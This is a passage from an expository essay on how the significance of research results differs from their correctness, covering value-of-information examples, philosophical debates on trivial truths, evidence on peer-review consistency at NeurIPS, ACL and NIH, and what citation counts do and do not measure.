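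The value of a result also depends on what other results people have. Once the company has run one perfect test, a second perfect test of the same system adds nothing. Two correct results can also be worthless separately but valuable together. Suppose engineers are thinking of connecting two machines. Each machine is equally likely to use either of two data formats, independently of the other. Connecting them gains 10 if the formats match and loses 10 if they differ, so the expected payoff is 0. Learning the format of one machine doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match or not. Learning both is worth 5, because half the time the engineers will find a match and gain 10. This is one reason why nobody can measure coverage by adding up the value of individual results.

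The formula applies to a narrow range of cases. *Information Systems in Management Science*, an article on how to evaluate information for business decisions, calls the definition straightforward but its application to real situations extremely difficult, if not impossible. Using the formula requires a list of the choices, payoffs and probabilities. A company can roughly estimate these for a safety test, but nobody can do so for a theorem about prime numbers, because nobody knows which decisions the theorem will affect, and some people want to know it without having a decision to make. The example shows that identical results can differ in value, but it doesn't provide a general way to measure significance.

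### Whether all truths are equally valuable

Step 3 would fail if all truths were equally valuable. Someone might argue that they are, because inquiry aims at truth and a true belief about dust is as true as one about stars.

Philosophers have usually used the telephone directory as their example of truths that may not be worth knowing. William Alston said that if we wanted only to accumulate truths, we could do nothing better than memorise one. Alvin Goldman doubted that there was any value in knowing the 323rd entry in the directory for Wichita, Kansas. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who turns down an evening of memorising the Topeka directory has missed an opportunity. McGrath and Fantl, in *Truth and epistemology*, describe a dilemma that seems to have motivated Ernest Sosa. We can hope to explain why we criticise careless beliefs if true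 belief is the only basic goal of thinking, but that goal should not give us a duty to learn the first number on page 356 of the phone book.

Few people claim that all truths are equally valuable. Stephen Grimm's *Epistemic Normativity* (2008) discusses Michael Lynch's view that any truth is worth having for its own sake, including the number of motes of dust on a desk. Lynch adds that our other concerns usually outweigh this value. His view also allows some truths to be worth far more than others. Pritchard's *Truth as a Fundamental Value* similarly outlines a way to treat truth as fundamental without valuing every truth equally.

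Sosa's solution, as Grimm reports it, was to separate judging whether a belief is well supported from judging whether its topic is worthwhile. A person who knows about guns can recognise a good shot even after coming to hate the use of guns. In the same way, we can judge whether someone has good grounds for a belief about blades of grass without thinking that anyone should spend a life counting them. Sosa assigned the choice of worthwhile topics to intellectual ethics. His division is close to the one between correctness and significance, and it allows a trivial belief to be as well supported as any other.

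Grimm thinks Sosa's account leaves something out. If you glance at your desk and guess that it has 18 motes of dust on it, you seem to do something wrong by believing your guess, even though the subject is trivial. He explains that other people depend on us for information, and we can't predict what they will need. Most people don't care whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child, but his biographer does. This is a good reason to verify dull results. Ecologists could use volunteers' ladybird records because enough of the records were accurate, and the volunteers did not need to know in advance what they would show. However, a fact that somebody may need one day is not, for that reason, as important as one that people need now.

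In *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2012), the philosopher Nick Treanor asks readers to imagine two doors with a true sentence behind each. One sentence gives the distance between two grains of sand, and the other says that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone curious about the world would choose the sentence about stars. Philosophers commonly conclude from such cases that inquirers want truths that are also important.

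Treanor thinks this conclusion does not follow, because the sentence about stars may simply contain more truth. If Affan has a daughter and a son, knowing about both children is better than knowing only about the daughter because you know more. The word "and" makes the difference obvious here, but grammar is a poor guide to how much truth a sentence contains. Bertrand Russell observed that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs.

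The same objection applies to Michael DePaul's more careful version of the argument. He compared a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. He expected most people to think the theory better. Treanor can reply that equal numbers of beliefs need not contain equal amounts of truth.

Treanor offers no way to measure how much truth a sentence contains, and he allows that truth may not be the only goal of inquiry. But if he is right, people who want knowledge purely for its own sake might rank results by the amount of truth in them, without mentioning anyone's interests. They could then drop people's aims and later uses from the second premise. They would still need something besides verification to rank the results, because Lean's check gives the same result for a theorem that contains a great deal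 of truth as for one that contains hardly any.

His objection does not affect the safety test. The test report contains the same amount of truth whether or not the company has signed the contract, yet it is worth 5 in one case and 0 in the other. Treanor could fairly answer that he was not discussing this kind of practical value. But practical value is a large part of significance for research that people fund to make better decisions.

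A proof assistant such as Lean can help with one comparison. Magnus accepts that more knowledge is better than strictly less, whatever one thinks about human interests. If one theorem includes another as a special case, Lean can confirm this, and the more general theorem is then at least as good to know. But few scientific theories include one another in this way, and, as Magnus points out, the rule does not determine how much the extra knowledge matters.

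### Answers to questions that already matter

If experts agree that a question is important before anyone can answer it, a correct answer would seem to be important because the question is, and nobody would need to judge the answer separately. For example, if Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians confirmed that the formal statement matched the conjecture, they would already know that the result mattered.

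In practice, this is a real exception. When a well-chosen question is waiting for an answer, a correctness check can supply the last piece of information anyone needs. But the people who chose the question had already judged its importance, and Lean would have accepted the proof even if they had chosen badly. So verification alone does not establish significance, though it sometimes can when combined with sound judgement about the question.

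Verifying a result does not always show that it matters, because people may want more from a result than to know it is true. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1850s whether four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that they are, using a computer to work through nearly two thousand cases. Many mathematicians were disappointed, since the proof gave them little idea why four colours suffice. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a complete formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. His proof left much less reason to doubt the computer calculations, but it did not provide the explanation that mathematicians had hoped for.

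A question can also lose its importance before the answer arrives. If a company commissions a safety test on Monday and signs a binding contract on Tuesday, the answer it receives will be correct but will no longer matter. Researchers can check just before they publish whether anyone still needs the answer, but that means checking the state of the world rather than their result.

Most research answers smaller questions that somebody hopes will help with a larger one, and this is where importance is least reliably inherited. The larger question may be undeniably important, but the claim that the smaller one helps with it can be false even when the smaller question has been answered correctly. In the example of the two machines, finding out whether their formats match is worth 5 to the engineers, but learning one machine's format has none of that value until they learn the other's. A researcher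 who solves one of ten steps towards a cure may have contributed a tenth of its value, or nothing, or nearly all of it if the other nine steps were easy.

The objection is therefore strongest when a team assigns a question it has already judged important and the answer settles that question completely. It is much weaker when an automated researcher breaks a large problem into parts itself, because even if every part passes its check, someone still has to judge whether the parts help solve the larger problem.

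### Testing significance later

Claims about significance often imply predictions. If a mathematician says that a lemma will help to prove other theorems, her colleagues can check in ten years whether it has. If a doctor says that a trial will change how hospitals treat a disease, researchers can later check whether hospitals changed their treatment. On this view, people can verify significance like any other empirical claim if they are willing to wait.

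Much of this is right, and it shows that significance can be established. Step 4 still holds, however, because the later test examines a different claim. Re-checking the proof of the lemma for ten years would not show whether anyone had used it. To find that out, the mathematician's colleagues would have to look at proofs that other people wrote after the lemma passed its first check. The argument therefore applies to checks of a result's own correctness, not to every later investigation.

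The later investigation can confirm a prediction that has no deadline but can never clearly refute it, because a lemma that nobody has used after thirty years may turn out to be useful in the thirty-first. The investigator must also choose which kind of outcome counts before collecting any data, because the data can't settle that choice. Other mathematicians may use a lemma that no engineer ever needs, and a trial may change what hospitals do without making patients any healthier.

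It is also hard to know what would have happened without the result. If a rival was about to publish the same lemma, the first discovery may have saved everyone only a month, even if the lemma appears in fifty later proofs. The value of information is the difference between the outcomes of deciding with an answer and deciding without it, and we can observe only one of those outcomes.

A historian could misjudge even the simple safety test. Nine times in ten, the test shows that the system is safe and the company deploys it as it would have done anyway, so the historian could truthfully write that the test changed nothing. The tenth time, the company holds back a product and no disaster follows, which may look like excessive caution to anyone who doubts the test. Yet the test was worth 5 when the company ordered it, because over a hundred such decisions the company would avoid about ten losses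 of 50, or 5 per test. A historian with a hundred cases and a good estimate of the losses could discover this, but one with a single case could not.

The wait is also a problem for anyone who has to act now. Funders can wait less time, but they will then see fewer of the result's uses.

### Whether significance is only opinion

Someone who thinks that significance is a matter of taste, like a preference for tea over coffee, may feel that the argument is beside the point. Step 4 would still be true, because checking a proof does not reveal what anyone likes, but there would be no further fact about the result to establish beyond whether it is correct.

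A judgement about significance is only partly like a preference for tea. In the safety example, the payoffs depend partly on what the company values. A company that cared more about the people its system might harm would put the loss from an unsafe deployment higher than 50. But once the company has settled the payoffs and the probabilities, the test is worth 5, and an executive who says it is worth 20 has made an arithmetic mistake. The executive could also be wrong about the probability that the system is safe, and engineers could produce evidence of the error.

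A scientist reviewing Philip Kitcher's book on the subject for American Scientist put his question as "Important to whom, and for what purpose?" Kitcher thought a claim about significance is incomplete until someone answers that question. Others can then often investigate whether the claim is true. Magnus stresses that this relativism about significance does not make truth relative. Two communities can care about different diseases and still agree about what causes each one.

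Magnus discusses Jeremy Simon's criticisms of Kitcher. Simon worried that if science aims at significant truth and each community decides what is significant, an experiment could stop being science because public taste changed on the other side of the world. Magnus thinks the problem comes from using significance to decide what counts as science. A doctor in the tropics who went on recording cases of syphilis after researchers had found the bacterium was still doing science. His records had become less useful because of how doctors could now fight the disease, regardless of how he felt about his work.

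Weber also left room for evidence about how to achieve an aim. He said that people can learn from natural science what to do if they wish to master life technically, but not whether they should wish to. Most disputes about research priorities are at least partly about how to achieve an aim. For example, two officials who both want fewer deaths from malaria may disagree about whether to fund a vaccine or better mosquito nets, and a trial could change either one's mind. The objection that significance is only opinion is strongest when people share no aim they could appeal to.

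Some philosophers think there are facts even at that level. Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout hold that the truth about the physical and social structure of the world is valuable in itself. On their view, physicists at CERN had good reasons to look for the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted, even if finding it never had any practical use. Magnus objects that Bishop and Trout give no argument that these reasons are objective. When physicists found the boson in 2012, they confirmed that it exists but did not settle whether it was worth finding for its own sake.

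## How well peer review judges significance

Peer reviewers usually have to judge a paper's significance before anyone has used it, and they often combine that judgement with their verdict on its correctness in a single score. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviewers have given each paper an overall score from 1 to 10. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 form, on which a score of 1 means "Trivial or wrong". Someone who sees only a 1 can't tell whether the reviewer thought a theorem was false, or true but pointless.

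### How review forms treat importance

Some journals try to keep importance out of the decision to publish. Reviewers for *PLOS ONE*, a general science journal that opened in 2006, assess whether a paper is technically sound and disregard how important it seems. Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which started in 2022, decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. The second requirement is easy to meet, because a paper on a narrow topic can pass if a few specialists would want to know the result.

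The biology journal eLife reports the significance of a paper's findings separately from the strength of its evidence. Since 2023 it has published the papers it reviews without accepting or rejecting them afterwards, although its editors still choose which submissions to review. Each paper comes with a short assessment in which editors and reviewers describe the significance of the findings, using terms from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, using terms from "inadequate" to "exceptional". They can therefore describe the evidence for a finding as "compelling" but the finding itself as only "useful".

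The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made a similar change for most research grant applications due from late January 2025. Reviewers used to score significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment separately. They now give one score for importance and another for rigour and feasibility, and only note whether the applicants have the necessary expertise and resources. But each reviewer still combines everything into an overall impact score, with no fixed weights, and this score has the most influence on which applications are funded.

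For its 2023 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) replaced the overall score that reviewers gave each paper with separate scores for soundness and excitement. Reviewers were to judge soundness without considering novelty. The organisers wanted to publish every sound paper somewhere in the association's publications and give the limited places at the main conference to the most exciting ones. They also thought that authors could usefully argue with a reviewer about soundness, but that arguing about excitement would mean trying to persuade reviewers, as ACL put it, "that their research tastes are wrong".

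### Two committees for the same papers

The clearest evidence on how far reviewers agree comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5 percent (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

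Most of the agreement was about rejections. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but only 22 were on both lists, so each committee turned down about half of what the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have turned down three-quarters. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence think the true share could be from 38 to 62 percent.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0 percent. Random decisions would have led to disagreement on 35.1 percent. The area chairs, who recommend decisions on papers, had marked some as borderline in their notes. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these notes to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

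| Papers counted as accepted | Average acceptance rate | Share the other committee would turn down | Share if both committees chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Actual acceptances, minus borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Actual acceptances | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Actual acceptances, plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

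The committees came closest to choosing at random when they picked papers for talks and spotlights, distinctions that only about 3 papers in 100 can receive. Of the 51 papers chosen by at least one committee, only 3 were chosen by both, and 26 were rejected outright by the other committee. These choices depended partly on how much a paper would interest a broad audience, so they probably reflect judgements of significance more than ordinary acceptances do. But with so few places, committees with similar views of what matters could still pick different papers.

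Some of the disagreement was about correctness. After announcing the decisions, the organisers showed chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers and received comments on 99 of the 203. In 48 percent of these responses, the chair called the paper borderline. In other cases, the committees had disagreed about how valuable the work was or how serious its limitations were, or one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. Some authors wrote a detailed reply only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores, which may have added to the disagreement.

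Reviewers could also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept whichever papers list the most references. The committees would agree perfectly, but for a bad reason. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be preferable, because one committee might then accept a kind of paper that another undervalues.

### Whether reviewers agree less about significance

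In the 2014 data, reviewers seem to agree less about significance than about correctness, as we would expect if significance is harder to judge. Reviewers gave each paper a quality score out of 10 and separately recorded whether it could have a major impact. The correlation between the two committees' judgments was 0.55 for average quality scores but only 0.27 for impact, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

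However, reviewers were supposed to consider originality and significance in the quality score too, so it did not measure correctness alone. The impact question also had only two possible answers, which loses information. If the committees' quality scores followed a bell curve and had been recorded only as top or bottom half, the correlation would have dropped from 0.55 to about 0.37. So part of the gap probably comes from the design of the form.

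Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a quality score was one reviewer's personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of a view shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general tendency to be generous or harsh, and an opinion of the paper specific to that reviewer. After they removed the generosity or harshness, the shared view and the personal opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores. But a personal opinion in this sense could reflect either taste or an error in the paper that the other reviewers missed.

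ACL's conference provides a better test because its reviewers rated soundness and excitement separately. The organisers classed each rating as positive or negative and counted how often all three of a paper's reviewers agreed. For accepted papers, they agreed about soundness 77 percent of the time but about excitement only 37 percent. ACL highlighted this difference in raw agreement in its summary.

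That difference is less impressive than it looks, because reviewers called nearly all the accepted papers sound and would often have agreed even if they had assigned those ratings at random. If three reviewers each independently called 92 papers in 100 sound, all three would agree on about 78 percent of the papers. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.6. For accepted papers, it was 0.03 for soundness, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 0.09 for excitement. Across all 3,847 papers, on the full rating scales, it was 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement.

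So ACL's reviewers agreed about equally poorly on both. But this comparison has problems. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68, and reviewers who liked a paper may have rated it highly on both. Both scores also tended to be higher when reviewers believed, rightly or wrongly, that they had guessed who wrote the paper. Excitement is not quite the same as significance, since a reviewer can find a paper dull and still recognise that other people need it. The organisers also doubted that close agreement about excitement would be desirable, because a field in which everyone is interested in the same thing may be stagnating.

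The evidence is too thin to say whether reviewers agree less about significance than about correctness. A stronger test would use results already known to be correct, such as theorems with carefully checked Lean proofs, mixed with others known to contain errors. One group of reviewers would judge only whether each result was correct, and another would judge only how much it mattered. The separate ratings at eLife and NIH could also help if those organisations released each reviewer's judgements from before the reviewers discussed the work.

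### Whether scores predict later influence

Researchers can also test reviewers by comparing their judgments with which work other people later use. Most studies of this kind count citations, which are only a rough guide to significance.

The largest studies concern NIH grants. NIH gives applications percentile scores, and a score of 5 puts an application among the best 5 percent. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and allowed for the applicants' earlier publications, previous grants and institutions. Grants with scores about 10 points worse produced, on average, 7 percent fewer publications and received 15 percent fewer citations. The reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants'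 CVs.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a gloomier conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained less than 1 percent of the variation in what the grants produced. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

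These findings are compatible. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score 10 points better went with roughly 96 more citations on average, a substantial difference. But citations varied by several hundred from one grant to the next, so the score was of little use for predicting how many a particular grant would produce.

Fang and colleagues also looked at a narrow range of scores, which weakens a correlation even if reviewers are just as perceptive. When scores barely differ, luck and other factors account for more of the differences in output. Percentiles for all applications run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of about 29, while the standard deviation in their sample was about 5.6. The correlation in their sample was about 0.09. If the same straight-line relationship and the same scatter held for all applications, the correlation would be about 0.4, and scores would explain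 about 17 percent of the variation in output. This is only an illustration, because NIH never funded most of the low-ranked applications and nobody knows what they would have produced.

Reviewers' ability to recognise hopeless applications does not help an NIH official choose between applications at the 5th and 15th percentiles. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers could identify only the top 20 percent, and NIH could then choose among these by lottery or according to its own priorities. This seems reasonable if the aim is to produce publications and citations, but less clearly so if reviewers prefer some of the leading applications for other reasons, such as a benefit to patients that citations would not reflect.

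Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they looked up the papers from the 2014 conference seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations on a logarithmic scale was only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

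The narrow range of scores among the accepted papers, which were mostly in the top quarter, could also explain some of this. If scores followed a bell curve and reviewers were equally perceptive throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. Given the sample size, 0.15 is barely consistent with the data. Reviewers probably did find it harder to rank the good papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the two correlations suggest.

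The reviewers' answers to the separate question about impact predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25, but even that explains only about 6 percent of the variation in citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence predicted citations because a clearly written paper makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more readers.

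### Rejected papers and novel proposals

Editors and reviewers who are right on average can still miss some of the most influential work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to Annals of Internal Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet in 2003 and 2004. They judged that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later drew fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals rejected 14 of the most highly cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

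Some of those 14 may have been better suited to specialist journals. The study also points to a problem that editors can't easily avoid. As summarised in *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, methods that raise the average quality of what a journal publishes may also make it more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work. An editor who rejects everything that looks doubtful will remove many bad papers and perhaps a few excellent ones that look odd.

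Editors make many of these decisions alone. According to the University of Vermont, a team that examined five years of records found that editors at Science rejected about 80 percent of submissions before peer review. The NeurIPS experiments compared committees of reviewers, so they can't show how consistently journal editors screen submissions.

Studies of other journals also suggest that rejected papers usually have less influence. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that articles in the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation averaged 34 citations, while papers that the journal rejected and other journals published averaged 14. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* reports that the 128 papers a general medicine journal accepted averaged 8.1 citations over three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions, including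 those never published.

Rejection can itself reduce citations, because it delays a paper and may send it to a journal with fewer readers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* partly controls for this by comparing each rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it. The rejected manuscripts still received only 40 percent as many citations as the median paper there. This is good evidence that the journals rejected weaker work on average, but the average could hide a few serious mistakes.

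Reviewers may be especially likely to undervalue novel work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. Random assignment makes it less likely that the novel proposals scored lower because they went to harsher evaluators. How far a proposal was from the evaluator's own expertise also affected its score.

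The low scores could still have been right, since novel projects may fail more often. To find out, a funder would have to support proposals that evaluators disliked and follow them for years. The physicists who ignored Lord Rayleigh's strange hydrogen experiments in 1947 lost nothing by being cautious about a surprising claim. But a funder who hopes for a few great discoveries may be willing to pay for many failures, and an evaluator who marks a proposal down because it is likely to fail would then be giving that funder the wrong advice.

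### Reviewing as submissions grow

NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, and by 2021 it had recruited more than 8,000 reviewers. Many researchers complained that its reviewing had become more arbitrary. The two experiments show no sign of this, since the committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of papers in 2014 and 23.0 percent in 2021. But the 2014 sample was so small that a rise or fall of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

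Conferences have grown further since then. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026. The organisers could still get nearly four reviews per paper, but these figures don't measure how carefully reviewers read the papers. Both NeurIPS experiments took place before AI systems could write a plausible paper or review. Another experiment with two committees would be the best way to find out whether agreement has changed.

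Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain how growth could make reviewing worse. In the model, authors choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on superficial signs of merit. If work designed for acceptance is easy to produce, reviewers receive more of it and save more time by reviewing superficially, which makes such work more likely to succeed. Under some conditions, a field's starting point determines whether it settles into this pattern or into exploratory research and careful reviewing. A temporary reform can have a lasting effect if it changes enough people's behaviour, but the effect of a smaller one fades. Liu and colleagues chose the model's numbers for illustration, so the model shows that this cycle is possible, but not that it is happening at any conference.

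Organisers could give some of tired reviewers' work to AI, but Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than human experts did. A conference that relied on these models might catch more errors but get worse at recognising which correct papers are worth reading.

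## What citation counts measure

Most of the studies that tested reviewers compared their scores with later citations, so those tests are only as good as citations are. A citation records that one paper listed another among its references. It does not record why the researchers listed it, whether they had read it, or whether their work would have gone differently without it.

### Why researchers cite

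Authors cite a paper to credit an idea, identify a method, disagree with a claim, or show a sceptical reader that respectable people agree with them. In 1977 the sociologist Nigel Gilbert complained that there was no accepted theory of why scientists cite some papers and not others, so nobody knew what citation data measured. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think later research has confirmed that no single number can sum up so many motives. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and leave out most of the relevant literature. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflected a paper's utility, not its quality.

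A paper's usefulness is part of why it matters. The most cited paper in history, with more than 300,000 citations, is Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on a method for measuring the protein in a solution. Lowry said he knew it was not a great paper, but biologists used the method constantly. If he had never published it, they might have cited another method, and the citation count doesn't measure how much worse off they would have been.

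Counts also depend on factors largely unrelated to a paper's content. An older paper has had more time to collect citations, and a paper in a widely read journal has more readers who might cite it. Researchers often find papers in other papers' reference lists, so each citation makes another more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton called a related pattern, in which famous scientists receive even more credit, the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication* extends the idea to topics, reporting that papers on arsenic and biphenyls drew twice as many citations as papers on aluminium, perhaps partly because large groups of specialists cite one another's work.

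Citations are distributed very unevenly. In psychology, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40 percent of articles receive five citations or fewer within three years, and only 1.3 percent receive more than 50.

Citations have also become more common. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, report that the median paper from the 1980s received 2 citations in its first five years, compared with 9 for the median paper from the 2000s. Researchers were publishing more papers and citing more sources in each one. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

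### Two papers that save the same number of lives

Suppose two papers each show doctors how to prevent a complication, one of breast cancer and the other of a neglected tropical disease, and each finding saves 1,000 lives a year. Researchers publish 10,000 papers a year on breast cancer and 500 on the tropical disease. In both fields, one new paper in 100 cites the finding. After five years, the cancer paper has 5 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 500 citations and the other has 25.

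Dividing each count by the average for its field does not necessarily correct for the difference in field size. Suppose that papers in both fields have 30 references, all to papers in their own field, and that neither field is growing. Each reference is a citation for another paper, so the average paper in either field will eventually receive 30 citations. The larger field has more citations, but they are spread over more papers. Dividing both counts by 30 therefore leaves the cancer paper ahead by 20 to 1.

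The correction does help when papers in different fields typically cite different numbers of references. If papers on the tropical disease had only 15 references each, and one in 100 still cited the finding, the average in that field would be 15 and the cancer paper's lead would shrink to 10 to 1.

The cancer paper may have helped more researchers and therefore mattered more to research, but patients and health ministries would want to know how many lives each paper helped save.

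### Asking researchers which papers mattered

One way to test citations is to ask researchers which papers influenced them. In *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016) emailed 19,546 researchers at three American universities, of whom 1,819 took part. Each participant saw up to ten pairs of papers, with the title, authors, journal and year but no citation counts, and chose the paper in each pair that had influenced their own research more.

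When both papers were among the ten most cited that a researcher had referred to, the researcher chose the one with more citations only about 51 percent of the time, and the size of the gap made little difference, even above a thousand citations. When both papers were the researcher's own, they chose the more cited one 61 percent of the time, and nearly 75 percent of the time when it had at least 50 more citations. When one paper was their own and the other came from the most cited group, they chose their own 61 percent of the time, although it almost never had more citations.

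Radicchi and colleagues conclude that expert opinion agrees with citations once researchers know both papers well and have no reason to favour one. This may overstate the agreement, because researchers often know which of their own papers are popular, and this could affect which ones they consider influential. Leibel and Bornmann raise the same problem in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), a review of another citation measure. The 51 percent figure, however, may understate how well citations measure influence, because a paper can greatly influence a field but have very little influence on one person's work.

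*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports on a study of ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which authors ranked their own submissions. They did so before most of the citations arrived, which limits how much citations could have influenced the rankings. Among accepted papers, those that authors ranked highly averaged 27.4 citations over the next 16 months, compared with 13.8 for those they ranked low. Among rejected papers, the averages were 12.4 and 6.4. Authors therefore seem to know something about their papers that later citations also reflect. But they may give more talks about their favourites, which would raise the counts whether or not the papers were better.

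Which papers researchers choose also depends on what they are asked. In *Perception of the importance of chemistry research papers*, Borchardt, Moran and colleagues (2018) asked chemists three separate questions about a 2003 issue of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*: which articles had the most citations, which were most significant and which they would share with other chemists. A chemist could reasonably name a different article for each question.

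Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013), in *The Assessment of Science*, analyzed two large collections of papers that scientists had scored for merit after publication. They concluded that the scientists judged merit poorly, with scores strongly affected by the journal's name, and that citation counts were also a poor measure of merit. They suggested that the journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to its recent papers, might be the best measure available, though probably still a poor one.

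This recommendation is odd because an impact factor combines editors' choices with the habits of people who cite. Averaging could cancel some of the errors in both. But Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki had no independent record of the papers' merit, and without one, we can't tell whether the assessors or the citations are wrong when they disagree.

### Recognition after decades

In 1901 the statistician Karl Pearson published a paper on fitting lines and planes to scattered points. The paper became a standard reference for principal component analysis, a method of simplifying large datasets, only after computers made the arithmetic easy. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts attention.

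Qing Ke and colleagues proposed a measure of this delay in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year when citations peak. For each year up to the peak, they subtract the actual count from the line's value and divide the result by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is zero. The sum of these results is the beauty coefficient. If a paper gets no citations for ten years and then peaks at 20 in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year and the coefficient is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rose along the line would score 0.

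The most extreme sleeping beauties often became important outside the discipline where they first appeared. Specialists in the original field may have judged correctly that a paper was of little use to them. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science concern practical applications.

A funder can't assume that a neglected paper will be recognized later. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the less likely it is to start attracting them, and that this chance falls rapidly. Citation data also can't show how many papers deserved attention and never got it, because those papers look the same in the data as papers that deserved none.

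### Citations of findings that failed to replicate

If citations reflected significance and significance required correctness, researchers would cite sound findings more than unsound ones. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) tested this on 80 papers in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. The half that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than the rest by the end of 2019, or about 16 more a year. The gap stayed much the same after the failed replications were published. In a sample of papers that cited the failed findings after that, only 12 percent acknowledged the failure.

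Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence for a more interesting result. In support, they point out that specialists who bet on which results would replicate predicted the outcomes fairly well, and that the papers the specialists doubted had more citations. But they concede that their data can't show why journals accepted the papers.

In a 2024 post also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the statistician Andrew Gelman and Carol Ting objected to sorting papers into replicable and nonreplicable according to whether one repeat study passed a p-value threshold. A repeat study can miss the threshold by chance. Gelman also objected to the publicity, with good reason. UC San Diego announced in *A New Replication Crisis* that replicable papers were cited "153 times less", when the difference was 153 citations.

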